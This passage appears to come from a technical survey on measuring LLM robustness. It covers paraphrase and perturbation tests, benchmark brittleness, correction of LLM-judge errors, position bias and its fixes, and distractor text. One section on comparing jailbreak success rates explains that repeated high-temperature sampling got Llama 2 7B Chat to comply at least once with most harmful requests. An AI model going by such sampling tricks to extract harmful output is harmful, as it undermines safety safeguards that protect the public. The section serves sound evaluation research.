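With this comparison, they revisited an earlier study that had found two Llama models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for exaggerated, expressive language and none for gender. They also checked 24 combinations of edit, question and model against random variation. Fourteen showed effects larger than random variation, but only two of those showed effects larger than paraphrasing. Testers who only repeated the prompt would have counted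 the other 12 as findings, though a harmless edit could explain them.

That doesn't show the models are unbiased. The study used only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed small effects, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would make the comparison too strict. A patient whose treatment changes with a pronoun also has a legitimate complaint, even if a paraphrase would have changed it too. The developer has found brittleness but needs more evidence before calling it gender bias.

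Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether people in short biographies were professors or nurses. Swapping the person's gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. But changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about 0.5. For a model undecided between the two, this would cut the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. Most answers stayed the same because the model was too certain of them for a shift of this size to matter. Testers who can see a model's probabilities should use them as well as the flip rate, which can understate a bias.

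### Separating hard questions from brittle answers

Brittlebench, from Meta, applies these ideas to whole benchmarks. It uses semantics-preserving perturbations, changes to an input that leave the correct answer the same, such as a typo or a new layout. Romanou and colleagues then ask how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the questions and how much from how they are written.

They score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, splits into two parts:

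total variance = variance of the items' average scores + average variance within items

The item part is large when a model gets some questions right in every version and others wrong in every version. The prompt part is large when the model gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total.

Take two questions, each in two versions:

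| Question | Version 1 | Version 2 | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The overall average is 0.75, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Each question's average lies 0.25 from the overall average, which makes the item part 0.25² = 0.0625. The prompt part is the average of 0 and 0.25, or 0.125. The brittleness score is 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds.

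A model that always gets three questions right and a fourth wrong also has an accuracy of 75% and a total variance of 0.1875. Its brittleness score is zero, because rewriting a question never changes whether the model gets it right.

But a model can have a high score even if few of its answers change. If it always gets 99 questions right and gets one more right half the time, its score is about 50%, although only one answer in 100 is unstable. Romanou and colleagues found that the prompt accounted for more than half of the variance on two of the benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, and suggest that this is because many models have largely mastered the material.

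### What Brittlebench found

The perturbations fall into four groups. Word-level changes include typos, missing function words and stray spaces. Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrasing rewords the question. Romanou and colleagues applied these perturbations to six multiple-choice benchmarks that cover general knowledge, science, maths and logic. They tested two commercial models and six open-weight ones from the Llama and Qwen families. They also ran smaller experiments on coding and word problems.

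The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most damaging perturbation in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
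| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

The headline drop of about 21% comes from Llama 3.1-8B, the weakest model in the study. Quotation marks around the prompt cut its accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, roughly what guessing would achieve. The two commercial models were much steadier on average, but word-level changes still lowered their accuracy by 6 to 9 points. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models, so these figures don't describe their current ones.

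The prompt part accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any change of order, including two closely matched models swapping positions.

### How far to trust the drops

Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once. If an answer changed, they could not tell whether the new wording or random variation was responsible, so they describe the part attributed to the prompt as an upper bound. They ran Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, which reduces this variation but may not remove it on a commercial service. Random variation could also explain some of the changes in ranking.

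The remedy is to run every version more than once and estimate random variation separately. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets out a design that separates the variance due to items, prompt variants and repetitions. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in outputs on creative tasks to differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt.

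Taking the worst perturbation in each group probably also exaggerates the drops, because the worst result from six word-level changes is likely to be partly due to chance.

Altering a question may also make it harder. To check that the perturbations kept the information needed for the answer, Romanou and colleagues had an LLM judge examine 2,400 questions with the four riskiest word-level changes. The judge found five failures, including one in which a change had split the phrase "greater than". Three human experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the judge 94% of the time.

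This is good evidence that the right answers stayed the same, but a question can keep its answer and become harder to read. The default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, and a person would struggle with some of that text too. In the coding test, the typos also changed the task in another way. Word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, largely because models copied the broken words into their programs, which then failed to run. Copying the typos is a fault, but it isn't evidence that the model had become unable to program.

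### When the judge makes the mistakes

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer, but testers often use an LLM judge to decide whether a refusal was unreasonable or a reply harmful. The judge's errors then become part of the measured failure rate:

measured rate = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

The hit rate is the share of real failures the judge catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs it wrongly flags. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 46% for system A and 60% for system B. This happens if the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate are 76% and 16% on system A, but 90% and 30% on system B. System B looks less safe only because the judge flags its outputs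 more readily.

If people label a sample of outputs, testers can estimate both error rates and reverse the formula, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. Testers need labels for each system, because applying A's error rates to B would give (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.73, making the false gap wider than before the correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real comparison in which using a shared correction led to high confidence that the wrong model was more accurate.

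Judges can be inaccurate enough for this to matter. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found them close to chance on average. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, one judge was right 45% of the time about Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of the time about those of a larger Gemma model. However, the study included only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most obvious refusals, so these judges should do better on an ordinary mix of outputs.

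Perturbation tests add the risk that the change may affect the judge instead of the model. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), some judges first called a passage neutral, then called it biased after researchers added noise that didn't change its meaning. Judges can also favour an answer because of its position. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking about 100 outputs by hand whenever testers use a judge on a new kind of attack or defence.

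### Why failure rates from different exercises rarely compare

Even a perfect judge would not be enough to make two published failure rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that both rates must estimate the same quantity and each exercise must measure it accurately. Comparisons of jailbreaks (methods of getting a model to break its safety rules) often fail the first condition.

In one published comparison, a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, and another, called GCG, had 31%. Much of the gap could have come from the number of attempts. Generation Exploitation generated 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG had a single answer per request. If a model complies with a request once in 100 tries, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

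Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, repeating each one 50 times with the randomness turned up. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model, though it used a different judge.

The requests may not test what the success rate is supposed to measure. The earlier study reported high success rates for ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break the rules.

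Small samples add uncertainty even when the methods match. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval is 41.7% to 58.3%, so another method that scores 55% may be no better.

The same problems affect ordinary faults. A flip rate from a test that misspells half the words can't be compared with one from a test that adds a single typo. Romanou and colleagues warn that harsher perturbations would automatically raise their brittleness scores. To find out whether a new model is steadier than the old one, a developer has to run both on the same items, with the same changes and number of attempts, and check the judge on each.

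Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that aims only to show that a fault exists, because it involves no rates to compare.

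## When the order of the input changes the answer

Position bias is a preference for an option, image or document because of where it appears in the input, as when GPT-4V recommended the state whose flag came first. Reordering the input is one of the cleanest tests a red team can run, because it changes no words, and four answer options are equally easy to read in any order.

### Options, verdicts, documents and premises

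Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved the correct answer to the same letter in every MMLU question. Llama-30B, an early open-weight model, scored 53.1% on the original questions, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. With the correct answers at A, it beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had led by 14 points on the original questions.

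A preference for D could be a preference for the letter or for the last position in the list. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues removed the letters and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write out the option it chose. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across positions of the correct answer. Removing the letters reduced it from 5.5 points to 1.0, while shuffling them, so that B might label the last option, reduced it only to 5.1. Most of this model's bias therefore came from the letters. Llama-30B still had a strong preference for certain positions after the letters were removed.

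LLM judges have a similar problem when they compare two responses. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four judges then compared the summaries in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they reversed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, choosing the first summary both times or the second both times.

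A judge that tossed a coin would also reverse itself on half the pairs, but its reversals would favour the two slots equally. DeepSeek-V3.1's reversals favoured one slot, and which one depended on where the article was placed. With the article above the summaries, the model chose the first slot in both orders about 52 times as often as it chose the second slot in both orders. With the article below them, it leaned towards the second slot. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article.

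Models often do worse on tasks in the middle of a long input. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Cui and Sang (2026) placed a reasoning task at different points among filler text. In five of the nine models, 76% of the wrong answers to tasks in the middle matched the surrounding filler, compared with 22% for tasks at the end. When they repeated the task at the end of an input of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), accuracy in all nine models came within 4 points of the score for tasks at the end. Paruchuri and colleagues found order effects with images too.

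The premises of a reasoning problem can usually come in any order as well. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) tested seven open-weight models on a very small problem of this kind, deciding whether a set contains a certain word. Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly when asked whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contained "East", but incorrectly when the set was (Hearts, Spades, Clubs).

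Hergert and colleagues tried every order of 22 small sets in thousands of phrasings, more than 60 million prompts in all. The models' accuracy ranged from 94.7% to 99.9%, but the share of questions that got different answers in different orders was much higher than the error rate. A set of four has 24 orders, and one wrong answer among them makes a question inconsistent. The errors were spread over many questions, each answered wrongly in only a few orders.

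### What training data contributes

A model can learn where the answer usually appears and use that as a shortcut, as Du and colleagues describe in question-answering models. *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) reports that BERT, an early language model from Google, scored 37.48% after training on passages with heavily skewed answer positions. When training accounted separately for how often each position held the answer, BERT gained less from learning the position itself, and the score rose to 81.64%.

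The best controlled evidence comes from dense retrievers, which turn queries and documents into lists of numbers and return the documents whose numbers best match the query's. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models four times each, with about 41,000 examples per run. The runs differed only in whether the relevant information was at the beginning, middle or end of the training documents, or was spread evenly across all three. In every model, the favoured position followed the position of the relevant information in the training data.

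Yu and colleagues measured sensitivity as follows:

sensitivity = 1 − (score at the worst position / score at the best position)

On one benchmark, BERT's sensitivity to position was 0.28 after training on data that focused on the beginnings of documents, 0.53 after training on data that focused on the ends, and 0.14 after training on balanced data. Across the benchmarks designed to test position, balancing the data reduced sensitivity by 56–87%. Ordinary data is far from balanced, since news articles put the main facts first and the relevant passages in MS MARCO, a widely used retrieval dataset, cluster near the start of documents.

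Language models can also add new skews to training data. According to *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025), when GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions, it put the correct answer at B or C about 80% of the time. A developer who trained a model on such questions without shuffling the answer options would pass the pattern on. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports position bias in reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, so post-training could teach the bias as well.

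The uneven frequency of answer letters in the training data does not fully explain the bias, though. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama models of different sizes, trained on the same data, did not consistently favour the same letter.

### What the architecture contributes

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's representation. In models that generate text, this information usually comes only from earlier tokens.

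Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out what this does before any training, when each token simply averages everything it can see. Take three tokens and two layers. After the first layer, token 1 contains only itself, token 2 is half token 1 and half itself, and token 3 is an equal mix of all three. The second layer averages these mixtures, which gives the following shares in the final position:

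- token 1: (1 + ½ + ⅓)/3 = 61%
- token 2: (½ + ⅓)/3 = 28%
- token 3: ⅓/3 = 11%

The first token gains because the later ones have already absorbed part of it. But transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's own representation past the attention step. If each layer takes half of its output from the old representation and half from the averaging, the shares become 32%, 24% and 44%. Both ends outweigh the middle, and the gap is much larger in deep networks. *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) gives the same explanation, with one-directional attention favouring the start and residual connections favouring the end.

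Chowdhury found the predicted curve in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network. Training preserved the curve's broad shape and added sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents. However, the curve shows how strongly each token can influence the last one, not how accurately a model uses that token.

The other suspected cause is position encodings, which mark each token's place in the input. The common rotary encoding makes the match between two tokens depend on the distance between them. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues) describes a trade-off in which such encodings weaken the influence of distant tokens while one-directional attention builds up the influence of early ones. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also attributes position bias to these two components.

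The curve that Chowdhury found was almost identical without the rotary encoding, so the encoding is not needed to produce it. The encoding also doesn't explain how models can tell absolute positions apart, since it supplies only distances. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace part of this ability to one-directional attention, because the number of tokens that a token can attend to depends on its position. They trace the rest to the first token, which can attend only to itself.

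*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the effects of training data from those of architecture. A decision model reads a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text, which makes it useful for quick jobs such as routing a customer's request. Liu and colleagues trained one on 891,107 examples, with the correct option spread evenly over all positions. Its average accuracy on seven datasets was 67.9%, but it was right in every order they tried on only 57.5% of questions. The gap between the two figures disappeared when they changed the architecture so that the options could not influence one another.

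Architecture allows order to affect the answer, and it biases an untrained model towards the start and end of the input. Training data largely determines which position a trained model favours, at least in retrievers, where it overrode the models' initial tendencies. But balancing the answer positions in the last stage of training is not enough to make a model ignore order. For large chatbots, how much architecture and data each contribute is unknown, because outsiders cannot retrain the models on rebalanced data.

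### Rotating the options and dividing out the prior

Testers can check whether order affects a judge's answer by showing it each pair of responses in both orders. Longer lists have too many orders to try them all, with 24 for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten, so testers often use rotations. They repeatedly move the first option to the end until the list returns to its starting order. Four options need only four rotations, and each option occupies each position once.

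Rotations also make it possible to estimate the bias and remove it. Zheng and colleagues call their correction PriDe. It treats the probability that a model gives a letter as the product of two things, its prior for that letter and its belief in the option behind it:

observed probability of a letter ∝ prior for the letter × belief in the option

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 30% to option X, 50% to Y and 20% to Z, but has a prior of 50% for the letter A and 25% each for B and C. When the options appear in the order X, Y, Z, multiplying each option's probability by the prior for its letter gives 0.15, 0.125 and 0.05. The first row of this table shows these products scaled to add up to 100%, and the other rows are calculated the same way.

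| Order of the options | A | B | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 46% | 38% | 15% | X |
| Y, Z, X | 67% | 13% | 20% | Y |
| Z, X, Y | 33% | 25% | 42% | Y |

A tester sees only the table, but can recover the prior from it by multiplying the numbers in each column. Each column contains X, Y and Z once, so every product includes the same three beliefs, and any difference between the products comes from the prior. The cube roots of the products are 0.468, 0.234 and 0.234. Scaled to add up to 100%, they give the prior of 50%, 25% and 25%.

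Dividing the first row by the prior gives 0.92 for X, 1.54 for Y and 0.62 for Z, or 30%, 50% and 20% after scaling. The corrected answer is Y, the option the model favors when order has no effect. In practice, testers estimate the prior by rotating the options on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and apply it to the rest, which then need only one run each. The method requires access to the model's probabilities.

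The correction assumes that the prior is similar across questions. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, it widened the gap between average accuracy and accuracy in every order from 10.4 points to 12.5, averaged over the seven datasets. They suggest that the order effects mostly depended on the particular question, so a single correction could not fix them, and that small datasets gave noisy estimates. Their training data was also already balanced, so there may have been little general preference left to remove.

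### Measurements from 2026

The bias is much smaller in many newer models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of moving the correct answer on eight models. These ranged from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters (weights), to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and GPT-5.2. They also hid one relevant document among 20 at five positions. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, for four of the models without their extended reasoning mode. The last column is an average over four languages.

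| Model | English, direct answer | English, after five examples | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 2.2 |

Size clearly helps, but asking the model to reason step by step often helps more. When answering directly, DeepSeek-V4 was no steadier than Qwen3-32B, which is about fifty times smaller. There are large exceptions outside English, such as 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 points for Qwen3-32B in Arabic. With 500 questions per position, gaps as small as two points in the document test could easily be chance.

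Li and colleagues call models with extended reasoning almost immune to position bias. Their evidence for multiple-choice questions comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to begin with. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, supports the claim with a wider range of reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ku gave eight models questions from the US law school admission test and found that shuffling the five answer choices had no meaningful effect on performance.

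*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) tested thirteen combinations of model and reasoning set-up, mostly with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, for position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears among the options. In twelve of them, questions that drew longer reasoning also showed more position bias, even after adjustment for accuracy, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.41. The researchers also cut the reasoning off at different points and had the model continue from there. A small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning switched to an option in its favoured position more often when the cut came later, with the share rising from 16% to 32%.

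*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a study of economic choices in which neither option is correct, adds evidence that step-by-step reasoning does not reliably reduce position bias. Reasoning raised the estimated bias of a Llama model from 0.17 to 2.63 and that of a Gemma model from 0.72 to 2.13. In a Qwen model, the bias changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. All four models in this test had 8 or 9 billion parameters.

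### Why the studies disagree

The positive and negative results on reasoning come partly from different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared the same models with and without step-by-step reasoning, whereas *More Thinking, More Bias* compares short and long reasoning within a model. The results can both be true if reasoning leads the model to a firm answer on most questions and the remaining bias is concentrated in those where it goes back and forth between answers. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, had a bias score of 0.019 overall but 0.071 on the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning.

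Model size explains some of the rest, but not all of it. Most of the evidence against reasoning comes from small models, but GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, changed 27.7% of its answers on the hard benchmark MMLU-Pro when Huang, Teng and colleagues shuffled the options in *Consider, Then Choose* (2026). It answered identical requests identically, so this was not random variation. However, they used it as a decision model, with no chance to reason first.

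Whether shuffling changes a model's answer seems to depend mostly on how close the options are. Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B score each of 20 options separately, so order couldn't affect the scores, and then checked when shuffling the full list changed its answer. More than a third of answers changed when the top option had less than 80% of the probability, compared with only 7% when it had at least 99.9%. More options make a model uncertain more often, which helps explain why the flip rate on one set of banking questions rose from 4.7% with two options to 17.0% with 20.

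The LSAT is at the easy end of this range, because each question has one right answer and the best models nearly always find it. GPT-5 correctly answered 98.8% of the larger question set. If it did equally well after shuffling, at most 2.4% of its answers could have switched between right and wrong.

The summaries were especially hard to choose between because Zarei and colleagues, having noticed that the judges favoured longer ones, held each summary to a tenth of its article's length. They interpret position bias as a fallback for judges that can hardly tell the candidates apart. Surprisingly, the pairs on which a judge reversed itself were barely more alike in wording or structure than the others. But nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases, and similar wording is only a rough guide to similar quality. GPT-OSS-120b, which reasons before it answers, had the lowest reversal rate, 24%,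 and even some of those reversals may be random, since its verdicts varied between identical calls.

Uncertainty between plausible answers explains the set questions less well. Three card suits clearly do not include "East", so this uncertainty cannot be the only cause. The models were older, though, and had instructions to answer with a single word.

The findings also disagree partly because the studies use different measures. Li and colleagues report differences in total accuracy, which miss some of the changes included in a flip rate. Liu and colleagues use a stricter measure, counting a question as right only if the model gets it right in every tested order. By this measure, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options and 44.2% with 151. Part of that drop comes from the test design, because they tested as many orders as there were options, which gave the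 model 151 chances to fail each question instead of four.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to ask the same question several times in different orders and combine the answers. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose D too often. Its developers asked each multiple-choice question with the options in three orders and took a majority vote. This changed four of the 50 test answers, all from wrong to right, raising accuracy from 84% to 92%. Four changed answers are weak evidence, but the method doesn't require training or access to probabilities.

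Averaging answers over several orders reduces order effects gradually, and each extra order requires another run. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the gap of 10.4 points fell to 7.0 with two random orders, 5.0 with four and 3.5 with eight. Running every rotation is slow for long lists. With 151 options, the typical response time rose from 41 milliseconds to almost 5 seconds.

Averaging over every rotation of the options still leaves some effect of order, because options that start next to each other mostly stay next to each other. Huang and colleagues found that even with this averaging, shuffling the starting order changed 10.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers to the 20-option banking questions. Their alternative, Runoff, has the model score each option alone, keeps a shortlist of at least three and averages over the rotations of the shortlist. With 20 options and a shortlist of three, the model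 processes 20 + 3² = 29 options, compared with 20² = 400 for rotating the full list.

The calculation doesn't use the original order, so that order cannot affect the result. On Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, shuffling changed no answers. Runoff was a little less accurate than averaging over all rotations on reasoning questions, where the shortlist more often left out the correct answer. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma scored 57.0% with runoff and 60.1% with averaging. Runoff also requires far more computation than a single run. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a method of the same design used 14 to 32 times as many tokens.

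A judge should be able to call a tie when it finds no real difference between two responses. Zarei and colleagues allowed ties and had their judges consider each criterion separately before deciding. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44–65% in every combination of judge and layout. But this figure measures only consistency, and a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent without being useful. Anyone who uses this method should also check how many pairs still get a winner and whether people agree with the choice.

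Developers can also train a model to give the same answer in every order, usually by shuffling the options in its training examples. Liu and colleagues trained their model on the same examples four times, with the options in a new order each time, and the gap fell only from 10.4 points to 9.5. With four passes in a fixed order, the gap grew to 14.2, so shuffling helped, but repeating the data seems to have cancelled most of the benefit. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets also fell, from 59.5% to 57.1%. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) proposes a different training method that uses a model's performance at its favoured positions to teach it to do better at the others.

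The most complete fix is an architecture in which order has no effect. In tree attention, each option is a separate branch that can use the question but not the other options, and every branch starts from the same position number. Only the final step, which picks the answer, uses all of them. Liu and colleagues trained a model this way and matched the ordinary model's average accuracy of 67.9%, with no order effect and only one run per question. Adding tree attention to the ordinary model without retraining lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points.

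Processing the options without the question also removed the effect of order but lowered accuracy to 60.5%. This version did especially badly on questions that asked which option was *not* true, presumably because the question could not affect how it processed each option.

Liu and colleagues trained models of only 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which choose from a list instead of writing text. Tree attention also requires someone to mark which parts of an input have no meaningful order. That is easy for a list of answer options but harder for a long conversation or a set of images, where a question may refer to "the second picture".

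## When an irrelevant detail changes the answer

Besides reordering a question's options, testers can add material that should not affect the answer, either unrelated text around the question or an irrelevant detail within it. In images, the detail is usually already there, such as a marker in the corner of an X-ray that happens to correlate with a diagnosis. These tests leave the question's original words intact, unlike typos and layout changes, which alter the question itself.

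### Nonsense before the question

The cleanest way to test the effect of surrounding text is to use text with no meaning. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) built ten passages of about 10,000 tokens each from random-letter pseudo-words such as "grfogdm". They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times without a passage and 20 times with one placed before the question, using each passage twice.

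For each question, they subtracted the model's accuracy without the nonsense from its accuracy with it. They then summarised these changes in two ways:

instability = average size of the change, ignoring its direction

worst-tail degradation = average fall among the worst-affected 10% of questions

Gains and losses cancel in the average change, as they do in overall accuracy, but not in the instability.

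Like flip rates, both measures come out above zero by chance alone. Zhang and colleagues estimated this chance effect by simulating the experiment using only answers given without the nonsense, then subtracted it. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, scores on the worst tenth of questions fell by 20.6 points, of which chance accounted for 10.6.

The table gives the corrected MMLU-Pro results for five of the models. Columns after the first are in percentage points. The models ran without reasoning or, where that was impossible, at the lowest reasoning setting.

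| Model | Accuracy without nonsense (%) | Average change | Instability | Fall in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The largest fall in the worst tenth of questions was 53.2 points, for Mistral Large 3 on the science benchmark GPQA. Picking the worst tenth after seeing the results could exaggerate such figures, so the researchers also picked the questions using half of the runs and measured the fall on the other half. The falls measured this way were mostly slightly larger.

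One of the affected questions was 22 / 2 + 9. GPT-5.4 had to choose an option and explain it briefly. Without the nonsense, it first chose 19, then worked through the sum, got 20 and corrected its answer. After the nonsense, it chose 19 again and wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. Zhang and colleagues sampled errors from the MMLU-Pro questions on which GPT-5.4 was badly affected, and 62% of them were new calculation errors.

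The affected questions differed from model to model. The changes on MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of 0.00 between pairs of models and 0.73 between two halves of the same model's runs, so the lack of agreement between models isn't just noise. A developer therefore can't use fragile questions collected from one model to check another. GPT-5.4's results tended to change more on questions it was already uncertain about, but the correlation was only 0.21, and its uncertainty did not predict whether the nonsense would help or hurt.

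Even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect, as did more natural text such as web pages and earlier, unrelated questions with their answers. Reasoning reduced the effect considerably. When GPT-4.1 worked step by step, the drop in its worst tenth on MMLU-Pro shrank from 19.7 points to 6.4. GPT-5.4 became much steadier with a low reasoning setting, but raising the setting from medium to high did not further reduce its worst cases.

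Post-training seems to make the problem worse. On the older benchmark MMLU, the fall in the worst tenth was 24.5 points for the base version of Gemma 4 12B and 40.7 points for the post-trained version. Average accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, so a developer who tracked only the average would have missed the larger fall.

### Which distractors do harm

In real use, the text around a question is rarely nonsense. A search tool, for example, returns documents on related topics, and some of them look like the right one. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) tested how much this resemblance matters. They placed a target problem among others of the same type, repeated the target question at the end, and told five small open-weight models to answer only that question.

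The problems were of three types. The arithmetic problems asked how many objects someone had left after a few exchanges. The chain problems described one invented substance turning into another over five steps and asked about the first and last substances. In the analogy problems, the model had to infer a rule, such as adding an exclamation mark, from coded examples and apply it to a new pair.

| Type of problem | Target alone | 9 others | 19 others | 49 others | Effect of making the others similar |
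|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 89.3% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 75.3% | −8.1 points |
| Chains | 93.3% | 93.8% | 90.8% | 78.6% | +4.0 points |
| Analogies | 75.5% | 41.9% | 38.3% | not tested | −31.3 points |

For arithmetic and chains, 19 other problems lowered the average score by only 2.5 points. The models again differed widely. With 49 other arithmetic problems, Qwen3-14B lost 1.5 points and Llama 3.1-8B lost 30.5.

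A distractor that resembles the problem hurts performance when it gives the model a competing way to reach an answer. For example, a similar arithmetic distractor might describe the same person giving away cookies instead of scones, but use different operations. Similar chains did no harm, presumably because the question named a substance that appeared in only one of them. The analogies are weaker evidence because a careful person might also get some of them wrong. Their distractors applied a different rule to the same kind of pair, and the prompt seems to give little indication of which rule the final pair should follow.

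A second task can also lower performance, depending on what it requires. Asking the models to remember three words did not affect their arithmetic, but asking them to count how often "the" appeared lowered their scores by 6.1 points.

Gupta and colleagues found larger effects with real documents. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models about legal contracts and scientific papers, and scored the overlap between each answer and the correct one. Adding 49 passages from other contracts lowered the average score on contract questions from 74.4 to 47.5. Adding six other papers lowered the average score on paper questions from 45.7 to 23.7.

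In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 11 datasets covering retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They gave each model the problems alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a look-alike passage that a language model had written to resemble the question. On one retrieval dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0% on the problems alone, 81.0% with random documents and 33.0% with look-alikes. On competition maths, look-alikes lowered its score only from 87.7% to 83.2%. This fits the pattern in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, since a fake document competes with the real evidence in a retrieval task but has little bearing on how to solve an equation.

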